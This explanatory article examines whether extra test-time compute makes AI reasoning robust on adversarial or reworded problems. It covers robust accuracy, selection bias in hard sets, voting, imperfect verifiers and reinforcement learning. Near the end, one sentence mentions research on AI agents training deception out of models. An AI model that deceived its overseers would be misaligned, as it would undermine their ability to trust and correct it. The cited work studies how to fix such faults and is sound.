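# Does more test-time compute make AI reasoning robust on adversarial problems?

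## How AI systems spend compute on a problem

Test-time compute is the computation an AI system uses to answer a problem, as opposed to the computation used to train it. For most of the history of language models, developers improved answers mainly by training bigger models on more data. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that scored higher the longer it worked on a question, and the other leading developers have since built similar models. The evidence that more test-time compute improves answers comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule.

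A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes how it produces each token. The model runs all the text so far through its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and gets a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a 200-token response takes 200 passes through the weights. The simplest way to spend more compute on a problem is therefore to write more before answering. The extra text also serves as memory, because each new token depends on all the text before it.

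The model's weights stay the same while it works on a problem. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from test-time learning, in which a system changes its own state, such as its weights or a lasting memory, in response to the problems it meets.

### How training produces long working

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long step-by-step working before it answers. Developers train this behavior mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A small example, in the style of a school competition, is to count the three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 10.

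The answer is 54, but it is easy to get 55 by mistake. The first digit must be at least 1, which leaves 9 units to share among the three digits, and the standard formula gives 55 ways to do that. One of those ways adds all 9 to the first digit, making it 10, which isn't a digit.

In training, the model writes a batch of attempts at a problem like this. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for 54 and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely. In the simplest version, nobody grades the working. But attempts that check whether the first digit could come out as 10 end in 54 more often, so training makes checking more common, and checking takes tokens. OpenAI reports in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, that training taught the model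 to correct mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and switch approach when the current one fails.

Training methods have changed less than the scores of the models they produce. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), describes fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning, then distillation, in which a model learns from other models' outputs. DeepSeek says it introduced no new algorithm in this process. It changed the data instead, using automated pipelines to generate tasks and practice environments in bulk.

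### One longer chain

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, formally describe how a system can use extra compute after training. They represent everything a model might write after a prompt as a tree, where each fork is a choice of token and each leaf is a finished response. A system can extend a single path, generate many complete paths and choose among the leaves, or score unfinished branches and choose which to extend.

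When most people say a model is "thinking longer", they mean it is extending a single path. On the digit problem, a model using a short chain applies the formula, writes 55 and stops. With a longer chain, it might recount by first digit, finding that ten of the numbers start with 1, nine start with 2, and so on down to two that start with 9. That makes 54 rather than 55, so the model goes back to find the error.

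This method spends all its compute on one candidate, which makes it simple to organize but vulnerable to early errors. Suppose an early step in the chain wrongly allows the first digit to be zero. The chain will then lead to 63 unless a later step corrects the error, and every later token depends on text that still contains it.

Most reasoning models now have a reasoning effort setting, usually ranging from low to high or beyond, that controls how long they work. According to Anthropic, the model receives the setting as an input alongside the prompt and has learned in training how to behave at each level. The setting isn't a hard limit on tokens. In a coding tool, a model at higher effort also reads more files and runs more tests.

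The same effort label can stand for quite different amounts of work on different models. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis work in large organizations, reports that two of its models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, treat "medium" as "high". A higher setting can also fail on questions that a lower one solved. In one comparison in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a model called Inkling solved a net 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts on five questions that it had solved at low.

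### Many attempts, then a choice

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so running it twice on the same problem can give two different answers. Repeated sampling uses this variation by drawing many independent attempts and choosing among them.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the digit problem, 54, in 40% of attempts, and answers 55 in 30%, 63 in 20% and 66 in 10%. Its single-attempt accuracy, p, is 40%. Its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 92% for five attempts.

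That 92% overstates how useful the system is, since a user wants one answer and pass@k only measures whether at least one of the k samples is right. One way to choose an answer is to vote, taking the most common one, which with enough samples will be 54. If the shares of 54 and 55 were swapped, though, adding samples would make the vote more likely to pick the wrong number. Another way is to use a verifier, which is anything that judges whether a candidate answer is right, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker for formal mathematics, or a second model that checks each solution and detects the impossible digit.

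o1 shows what choosing well can be worth. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI reported an average of 74% with one sample per problem and 83% with a vote among 64. Drawing 1,000 samples and ranking them with a learned scoring function gave 93%. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model without the long working, averaged 12%.

Hariri and colleagues measured the gap between how often models find a correct answer and how often they select it. They drew 80 responses to each of 120 competition problems from each of 20 configurations of open-weight models. The median pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts, rose from 56% with one attempt to 82% with 80. The median share of problems on which all 80 attempts were correct was 15%. The strongest model on single attempts, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, was right 76% of the time with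 one attempt and produced at least one correct answer in 80 attempts for 92% of problems. Voting raised its accuracy to only 78%. Choosing the response with the highest average token probability lowered accuracy to 66% as the number of responses grew, which was worse than using a single attempt.

Sampling can also be combined with longer chains. In another experiment, on 186 problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions, the same researchers drew 80 responses per problem from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and had another model pick the best without seeing the answer key. Accuracy was 58% at low reasoning effort, 76% at medium and 82% at high. Even at high effort, on about 12% of the problems, the selecting model picked a wrong response although at least one of the 80 was correct.

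### Search and agent loops

In search over partial solutions, the model writes several openings, a scorer estimates how promising each one is, and the system extends only the best. For the digit problem, one opening might read "let each digit run from 0 to 9" and another "take the first digit case by case". A good scorer rates the first opening low because it allows a leading zero, so the system drops it and uses the saved compute on the second. A bad scorer may lead the system to drop the opening that works. Hariri and colleagues point out that if every route to the answer is gone, no later computation can recover it.

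In an agent loop, the model writes a command, software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model continues from. The digit problem becomes almost trivial, because the model can write a few lines of code that check every number from 100 to 999 and read the answer, 54, from the output. On larger jobs the loop may run for hours, and files, notes and test results record the state of the work between steps. In practice the categories overlap, since an agent run is often one long chain with tools attached, and a system can start several runs and choose among them.

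The software around the model, called the harness, feeds it the task, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The harness can matter as much as the model does, so a score on an agent benchmark measures the two together. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on a benchmark of interactive puzzles. One carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the other preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. At the same high effort setting, the model scored 54.8% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second.

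Agent loops can also use far more compute than a single written answer. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, varied the number of tokens that agents could use per task. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no tested model finished with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluation capped at 1 million tokens would have recorded all of these tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

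But the gains varied a lot by subject. They were largest where an agent could check its own work by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget.

### From benchmark curves to other problems

People expect more compute to help largely because of plots that show scores rising with compute. The original plot, in the o1 announcement, showed AIME accuracy climbing steadily with compute on a logarithmic scale. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, provides a current example. Across the five effort settings of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the tokens the model wrote over the firm's whole index rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million, and its score rose from 58 to 66. Because the index combines several benchmarks, those eight points aren't eight percentage points of accuracy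 on any one test.

A test-time compute curve shows, for each budget B, the average score a system earns with that budget on problems drawn from some distribution. The average doesn't have to rise with the budget. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, moving from low to high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. The curve also depends on the distribution, so a curve measured on competition problems may not hold for other problems.

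One reason they might is contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies in a model's training data. A model trained on the digit problem can write "54" after a page of convincing working, whether or not that working leads to the answer. Benchmark builders try to prevent this by keeping problems private. Only 12 of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, were public when Our World in Data (2026) described it in April. Keeping problems private addresses copying, but it doesn't show how a system will perform on other kinds of problems.

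Extra compute can help much less on one version of a problem than on a logically equivalent one. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 logic problems about what is in front of or behind what, each in an original form and a logically equivalent one. At medium and high effort, accuracy stayed close to perfect on both versions up to a fairly large problem size. At double that size, going from low to high effort raised accuracy from 64.5% to 94.0% on the originals but only from 53.0% to 65.0% on the equivalent versions, even though the model wrote more reasoning for the equivalent versions at high effort. These problems were not chosen to make the model fail, so the question remains whether the gain holds on problems built to be different or difficult.

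## What makes a set of problems adversarial

A set of problems is adversarial if someone designed or selected it to expose a system's failures. Such a set creates a special case of distribution shift, which is any difference between the problems a system was trained or scored on and the ones it is now given. Whether the system counts as handling the shift depends on which changes are considered fair and whether it must handle all of them or only most.

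### Average and worst case

Take N original problems, x₁ to x_N, and a set T of permitted changes, which includes leaving the problem alone. Let a(xᵢ, t) be 1 if the system answers problem xᵢ correctly after change t, and 0 if it doesn't. With |T| as the number of changes, there are two natural scores:

Average accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/|T|) Σₜ a(xᵢ, t)

Robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minₜ a(xᵢ, t)

The minimum is 1 only if the system solves every version of a problem, so robust accuracy is the share of problems it solves in every version. A system generalizes robustly over T if its robust accuracy stays close to its accuracy on the original problems.

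Average accuracy and robust accuracy can differ widely. Suppose there are ten problems with five versions each, and the system fails ten of the 50 versions. Its average accuracy is 80%. Its robust accuracy is also 80% if the failures cover all five versions of two problems, but zero if each problem has one failing version. Scattered failures occur in practice. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested a Qwen model on rewrites of 399 questions it had solved in their original wording. The model failed at least one rewrite for 93 of the questions, and for 92 of those 93 it solved at least one other rewrite.

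Robust accuracy is called "effective accuracy" in *UGMathBench* (2025), "worst-case accuracy" in *DynaMath* (2024), and the strict score in *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025). Yao and colleagues replaced the constants in competition problems with variables and generated up to five versions of each problem. On the 2025 AIME, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort scored 93.4% on the original problems and averaged 87.0% across the versions, but it solved every version of only 76.7% of the problems.

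Some of that drop may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If a model has a 97% chance of solving each version, independently, it will solve all of four versions 89% of the time and all of ten only 74% of the time, even though no version is harder than another. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of versions and runs.

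*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture, measures both consistent and occasional failures. It groups prompts into families of four and estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right in four attempts at each prompt. The top five of the 18 models tested were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but scored only 80.5% to 92.4% on whole families. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that the model failed on every run, and half from prompts that it sometimes solved. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and passed 92.4% of families. It would have passed only about 70% if its errors had been independent. It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts that it failed nearly every time, and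 those failures look like real weaknesses.

Averaging over runs before taking the worst case also reduces the role of luck. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this sort to label answers as robust or spurious. The worst-case drop is max over φ of (a₀ − a_φ), where a₀ is a model's accuracy over repeated runs on the original problem and a_φ is its accuracy on one family of rewrites φ, such as paraphrases or typos.

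### Five kinds of shift

Adding a change to T can lower robust accuracy but never raise it, so researchers need to choose T before they see the results. The changes they study fall into five kinds. The examples below start from the digit problem, whose answer is 54.

| Kind of shift | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite that keeps the answer | How many integers from 100 to 999 have digits totaling ten? | 54 |
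| Edit that changes the answer or method | Make the total 11 instead of 10 | 61 |
| Larger instance | Use six-digit numbers instead of three-digit ones | 2,001 |
| New rule | The middle digit counts double | 29 |
| Search for failures | Generate thousands of counting problems and keep those the model gets wrong | Varies |

Changing 10 to 11 changes how many combinations must be excluded, though the edit looks about as mild as rewording the question. The standard formula now gives 66 combinations, five of which include a "digit" of 10 or more, where before only one did. A model that has learned to apply the formula and subtract one will answer 65 instead of 61.

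Searching for failures selects problems rather than changing them. A search can use any of the methods for changing problems, or none, and it can be automated.

### Harder, different or invalid

A system that fails the six-digit version may have a brittle method, or it may have a sound method and slip in the longer calculation. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, raise the same problem with edited numbers, so they scramble only the text, for example by reversing the order of the words. Each change must meet four conditions: it adds and removes no information, a program can undo it exactly, a person with pen and paper can undo it too, and the prompt states the rule.

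These conditions leave the mathematics unchanged but add some work, because unscrambling text takes tokens. Golikov and colleagues counted a response as a failure if it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, so a drop in accuracy could partly reflect that limit.

It is also hard to tell whether two sets are equally difficult, because people and models struggle with different things. Kelly and colleagues found a negative correlation (−0.64) between human and model accuracy across 19 task categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve. Counting objects was among the easiest categories for people but among the hardest for models.

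An invalid item has no settled right answer, or has a wrong one in the answer key. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid item as one with a consistent question that gives enough information to fix the answer, and a key that is correct down to its units and format. Of the 2,500 expert-level questions in the widely used benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), 668 passed unmodified. The team repaired 1,143, in some cases only in the worked solution, and left 689 undecided. Correcting the question or the key raised models' scores on those items by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points, so many of the original "failures" were due to errors in the benchmark. A separate study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), found an incorrect or unphysical reference answer in 16 of the 99 physics questions it reviewed closely.

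A shifted problem has to meet one more condition, which is that ignoring the change shouldn't earn credit. *MatheMagic* (2025) gives models altered rules of arithmetic, but for 400 of its 2,025 questions the altered answer happens to equal the ordinary one. Without any worked examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.8% on the full set and 0.0% once the researchers removed those questions. All of its apparent success came from ignoring the new rule. (This doesn't apply to rewrites that keep the answer, where ignoring the new wording is the right thing to do.)

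Some changes to a problem need much more checking than others. According to *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), renaming variables keeps a problem equivalent by construction. The paper's deeper variants needed a panel of model judges, and a manual audit of 10% of the accepted ones found no substantive errors. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used automatic checks to reject 1,200 of 5,673 machine-written candidates. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families whose starting prompt at least three of four people could solve, and removed 115 for ambiguity, wrong answers or unfaithful variants.

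If the scoring gives credit for pointing out the flaw, an unsolvable problem can test whether a system detects it, though not how well the system solves problems. Golsefid included questions with impossible premises and gave credit for objecting to them. Three of the four models scored only 7% to 8%, typically doing the arithmetic and returning a number. None was a current frontier model; the strongest was o4-mini.

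Mixing such items with ordinary rewrites makes a worst-case score hard to interpret. One of the seven families that Ishraq and colleagues describe adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct reply is that no solution exists. On olympiad problems, this family determined the worst-case drop more often than any other, though the estimate is based on only seven problems. A model could be unaffected by changes in wording and still get a poor score because it doesn't check whether a problem's premises are consistent.

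### The selection trap

Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 problems with probability 0.9, independently on every run. In one run it fails about 100 of them, and someone collects those into a "hard set". The model's score on this set from that run is 0%, because the set contains only problems it failed. If the model tries the same 100 problems again, it will solve about 90, because they were no harder for it than the other 900.

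Suppose a second model always solves 900 of the problems and never solves the other 100. It also scores 90% on the first run and 0% on the collected failures, but it scores 0% again when those failures are rerun, so only a fresh run can distinguish the two models.

This can exaggerate the benefit of test-time compute. Suppose a researcher collects the problems the first model failed at low effort, and the model solves 95% of them when rerun at high effort. If a second run at low effort would have solved 90%, the extra compute added only five percentage points.

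Selecting problems that a model solved creates the opposite illusion. If a study keeps only the problems the model got right on one run, its score on the original wordings is 100% by construction. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem under any wording will then seem to drop ten points when the problems are reworded.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured a similar effect in image recognition. Other researchers had built a second test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, and tried to match the original photos on how often human annotators accepted the label. Models scored 11.7 points lower on the new set. But each acceptance rate came from only a few annotators, so some new photos were included because of lucky ratings and were harder than they seemed. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected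 for this, only about 3.6 points of the gap remained. They compare the problem to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which then look identical to rigged coins.

Building a hard set from the problems a model fails also selects for bad questions. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 problems have a wrong key, which the model never matches, and it solves 90% of the other 980. It fails about 98 sound problems and all 20 bad ones, so 17% of the hard set is invalid. A better model that solves 99% of the sound problems fails only about ten of them, and two-thirds of its hard set is invalid. A stronger model's failures therefore need more careful checking. *Humanity's Last Exam* tried to filter out questions that existing models could answer, and it describes the low scores as "partially by design". Questions with wrong keys would easily have passed that filter.

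In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of filtering with 18 older language models. The filtering disproportionately selected examples on which human labelers disagreed. The ranking of models changed with the choice of filtering model, and a model scored much worse when it was built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

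Using separate models for selection and scoring avoids part of the problem. Kelly and colleagues had five models attempt each starting prompt four times, and kept the prompt only if at least one attempt contained an error. Even if every model had an error rate of only 3% on a prompt, there would be a 46% chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts, so many prompts could pass the filter through bad luck alone. But they then scored 18 other models, whose scores aren't affected by those random errors.

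### The gap as compute grows

The robustness gap is accuracy on the original problems minus accuracy on their shifted versions, at the same compute C:

G(C) = A_original(C) − A_shifted(C)

Compute here should be measured in tokens or money rather than by effort setting, because a model may write more on the shifted version at the same setting. Replacing A_shifted with robust accuracy gives a stricter gap.

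As C rises, the gap narrows if the shifted problems gain more accuracy than the originals, stays the same if both gain equally, and widens if the originals gain more. It widened for GPT-5.4 on the larger logic problems described earlier, from 11.5 points at low effort to 29 at high effort. Accuracy on the equivalent versions also rose, so the wider gap doesn't mean that the extra compute did harm.

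The effect of more compute varies with the model and the task. In experiments by Kelly and colleagues, raising effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's score on whole families from 63.1% to 80.5%, while Gemini 4 Neon's score barely changed between low effort and its highest setting. Carbon gained 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and 3.1 points on vision tasks.

A small gap can also result from an easy test. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so once a model nears that ceiling on both sets, the gap has to shrink. In the set Yao and colleagues used from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, DeepSeek-R1 solved every original problem and lost only 3.6 points when it had to solve all the versions. On the 2025 AIME, where it started from 81.5%, its score fell 20.2 points under the same requirement. A test can also be too hard. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that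 a set no model solves distinguishes between models as poorly as one that every model solves.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose accuracy on the original problems with compute C is A(C) = 1/(1 + e^(4 − log₂ C)), an S-shaped curve, and the shifted problems always need exactly four times the compute to reach the same accuracy, so their accuracy is A(C/4).

| Compute | Original | Shifted | Gap (points) |
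|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| 32 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |
| 64 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 38.1 |
| 256 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 |

The shift quadruples the compute needed to solve a problem at every budget. But someone who tested only budgets from 1 to 32 would report a widening gap, while someone who tested only 64 to 1,024 would report that compute had closed it.

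That factor of four is the compute multiplier, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on the shifted set divided by the compute needed to reach it on the originals. In the table, 88.1% accuracy takes 64 units on the originals and 256 on the shifted problems. Similarly, GPT-5.4 needed high effort on the equivalent versions of the logic problems to do about as well as it did on the originals at low effort. If accuracy on the shifted set levels off below the target, more compute of the same kind won't raise it to the target, so no finite multiplier exists.

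Calculating the multiplier requires measurements at several compute budgets, and the result is unstable where the curves are nearly flat, because a small error in accuracy there produces a large error in compute. Testing many variants of a problem adds less precision than their number suggests, because models tend to get them all right or all wrong. *ASyMOB* (2025) has 35,368 variants of 100 algebra problems, which carry about as much information as 1,440 independent questions. Accounting for this widened its 95% confidence intervals from roughly 0.5 points to 2.4 points, more than the gap in the last row of the table.

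## Why extra compute might or might not carry over

More compute can close a robustness gap only if it raises accuracy on the shifted problems. The argument that it will has four premises. First, longer reasoning lets a model do computations that don't fit in a single pass through its weights. Second, models detect many of their own mistakes, so extra reasoning corrects errors instead of adding more. Third, checking an answer is easier than finding one, so a system that makes many attempts can pick out a good answer. Fourth, training teaches models general procedures, such as splitting a problem into cases, rather than answers to particular problems.

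None of these premises depends on a problem's wording or origin, so if they held everywhere, extra compute should help on shifted problems too. But each holds only in some settings, and problems chosen to expose failures will tend to include cases where the premises fail.

### Computations that need many steps

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups many times. To find the ball, you have to follow the swaps in order. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in a single pass, however long the list of swaps is. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, every new token gives it another pass.

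Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved formal versions of this intuition in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems suited to shallow, highly parallel computation. If it can first write a number of tokens polynomial in the input length, it can solve any problem that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. This is an advantage only if the second class of problems is larger, as complexity theorists generally assume. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved the finer-grained result that T written steps are enough to reproduce any circuit of T logic gates.

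These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They are also more relevant to shifts that add steps to a problem. Tracking twice as many swaps takes more steps, which is a clear reason to spend more tokens. A reworded problem usually needs no more steps than the original, so if a model solves the original but fails the reworded version, a shortage of steps probably isn't the cause.

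Longer chains of reasoning also have more steps where an error can occur. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an error, a chain of 1,000 steps is free of errors only 37% of the time. If the model catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, the chain ends with no uncorrected errors 90% of the time. The benefit of longer reasoning therefore depends heavily on how well the model corrects its errors.

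### Catching mistakes

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested error correction by tampering with models' working. They took nine open-weight reasoning models and 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all the models had solved. They cut off each model's working at points from 10% to 90% of the way through and changed what it had written. Some changes added a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, while others put in random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of some working on an unrelated topic. The model then continued from the altered text eight times, and it counted as robust if at least five of the continuations reached the right answer.

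Most of the models recovered almost every time. The two strongest still got more than 99% right after five wrong steps were inserted at separate points in their reasoning. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt. That share jumped after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

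Recovering from a disturbance takes extra compute. A wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer for eight of the nine models with reported lengths, and about 390% longer for the other, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened every model's reasoning by more than half, and the smallest model's by 665%. A model that can recover from a disturbance could therefore still fail the problem if its token limit is tight.

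Rewording a model's own reasoning without altering its content lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The reworded text contained less than half as much doubt as usual. The models continued in the same confident style, and many stopped much sooner. Their error-checking seems to depend partly on stylistic habits, which an unfamiliar kind of problem may not trigger.

The experiment also made the errors fairly easy to catch, because the models could already solve the problems and a different model had written the wrong steps. A model's own errors often come from a misunderstanding that will also affect its checking. If it treats the standard formula as sufficient for the digit problem, recalculating will give 55 again.

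Models also find errors much more reliably in some types of problem than in others. When von Recum and colleagues asked models to locate the first wrong step in a solution they were given, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 91% of multistep arithmetic problems but only 64% of word-sorting problems. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78% and 29%.

### Voting can widen the gap

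Extra compute can also go into separate attempts. Suppose each problem has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability p, independently on each attempt. A vote among 25 attempts is right if at least 13 of them are:

P(vote is right) = Σⱼ₌₁₃²⁵ C(25, j) pʲ (1 − p)²⁵⁻ʲ

Here C(25, j) is the number of ways to choose which j attempts are right. If p is 60%, the vote is right about 85% of the time. If a shift lowers p to 40%, that falls to about 15%. Voting therefore widens the robustness gap from 20 points with single attempts to 69 points. With 101 attempts, the two accuracies would be about 98% and 2%.

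If the single-attempt accuracies had been 80% and 60% instead, the vote would have raised them to nearly 100% and 85%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 15. Voting amplifies the model's most common answer, so the result depends on whether the shift changes which answer is most common. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as 54 did in the earlier example.

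Average accuracy alone isn't enough to predict how much voting will help. If a model with 60% average accuracy solves each problem on 60% of its attempts, voting helps a lot. But voting does nothing if the model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how accuracy on individual problems changed with up to 128 samples, using four small models and seven benchmarks. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose toward 100% on some problems, fell toward zero on others, and stayed at 100% or zero on others still. Benchmark averages rose because the improving problems usually outnumbered the worsening ones and gained more accuracy than the worsening ones lost. But a benchmark average is a poor guide to problems picked because a model fails them, since such a set could easily contain more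 problems that worsen with extra samples.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier can select a right answer that would lose the vote. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, for example, but multiplying 83 by 97 quickly confirms them. Other answers have no quick check. To confirm that 54 is the right count in the digit problem, a verifier has to count again, by the same method or another.

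Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. If a single attempt is right with probability p, it is right and accepted with probability p, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). So the first answer that the verifier accepts is right with probability

p / (p + f(1 − p))

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction f = 5% of wrong ones. If single attempts succeed 30% of the time, the first accepted answer is right with probability 0.30/0.335, or about 90%. If they succeed 1% of the time, that probability falls to 0.01/0.0595, or about 17%. Drawing more samples doesn't make the first accepted answer more likely to be right. It only makes the verifier more likely to accept something, which takes about three attempts on average in the easier case and 17 in the harder one.

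To get back to 90% on the harder problems, the verifier would have to accept only about one in 900 wrong answers, instead of one in 20. Extra compute might achieve this if it is used for checking rather than sampling. Requiring approval from two verifiers whose mistakes are independent would cut f from 5% to 0.25% and raise the 17% to 80%. But running the same test suite twice adds nothing, and two model judges with similar training will probably make similar mistakes.

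Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming tasks. They used a benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the verifier, then ran a larger hidden set to check which accepted programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to integers passed the ordinary tests, which contained only integers, but failed the hidden ones.

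Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For some of these models, even the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples could have raised their accuracy to that level.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if compute was free. Easy tasks usually produce an accepted program early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where p is low and false positives are common. The size of this effect varied a lot between models, and most of it came from tasks with poor tests. The models are now old. The formula still applies to newer ones, but a more accurate model has a higher p and so benefits more from the same verifier.

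Proof checkers are the main exception. They don't accept invalid proofs, so f is zero and any accepted proof is correct. As long as p isn't zero, repeated attempts will eventually produce one, after 1/p attempts on average. If a shift makes success 30 times rarer, it takes 30 times as many attempts. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

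A shift in the problem can also make the verifier less reliable. If the middle digit now counts double, a program that tests every number from 100 to 999 needs only a small change and is as reliable as before. But a model judge that has memorized the original problem might accept 54, although the answer is now 29.

### Judging without a ready check

Many tasks have no test suite or proof checker, and only someone's judgment can verify an answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) studies one such task, deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Anthropic explains that human judgment has to serve as the answer key, so the benchmark relies on cases where researchers agree.

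Ten researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, with strong confidence, scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The models they tested scored between 41% and 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

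They also varied the reasoning effort of five models. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at its highest setting, and from 46% to 58% in a format where it rated one proposal at a time. None of the other four models improved in both formats. With only 92 pairs, each score has a standard error of about five points, so Fable 5's gain is suggestive at best.

Some of the models' errors were systematic, so drawing more samples wouldn't remove them. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability that a model assigned to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 still had this bias at its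 highest effort, so it was partly applying the wrong standard in its longer reasoning.

A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models used few tokens and had no web search. That is a reasonable objection to treating 60% as a ceiling. The models might do better with more thorough research, but the effort experiment didn't test that.

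AI systems have done much better at research when they could measure the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had AI agents look for ways to train faults such as deception out of models, using public benchmarks to measure what worked. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) asked models to design a series of machine-learning experiments and draw conclusions from each result. The best model, Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models and tasks differ from those in TASTE, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the contrast fits the verifier arithmetic, in which extra attempts help little without a reliable way to identify the good ones.

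### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, so if the model never solves a problem during training, it gets no reward to learn from on that problem. Some researchers therefore suspect that the training mostly sharpens a model, meaning that it raises the frequency of solutions the model could already produce without adding new ones.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems.

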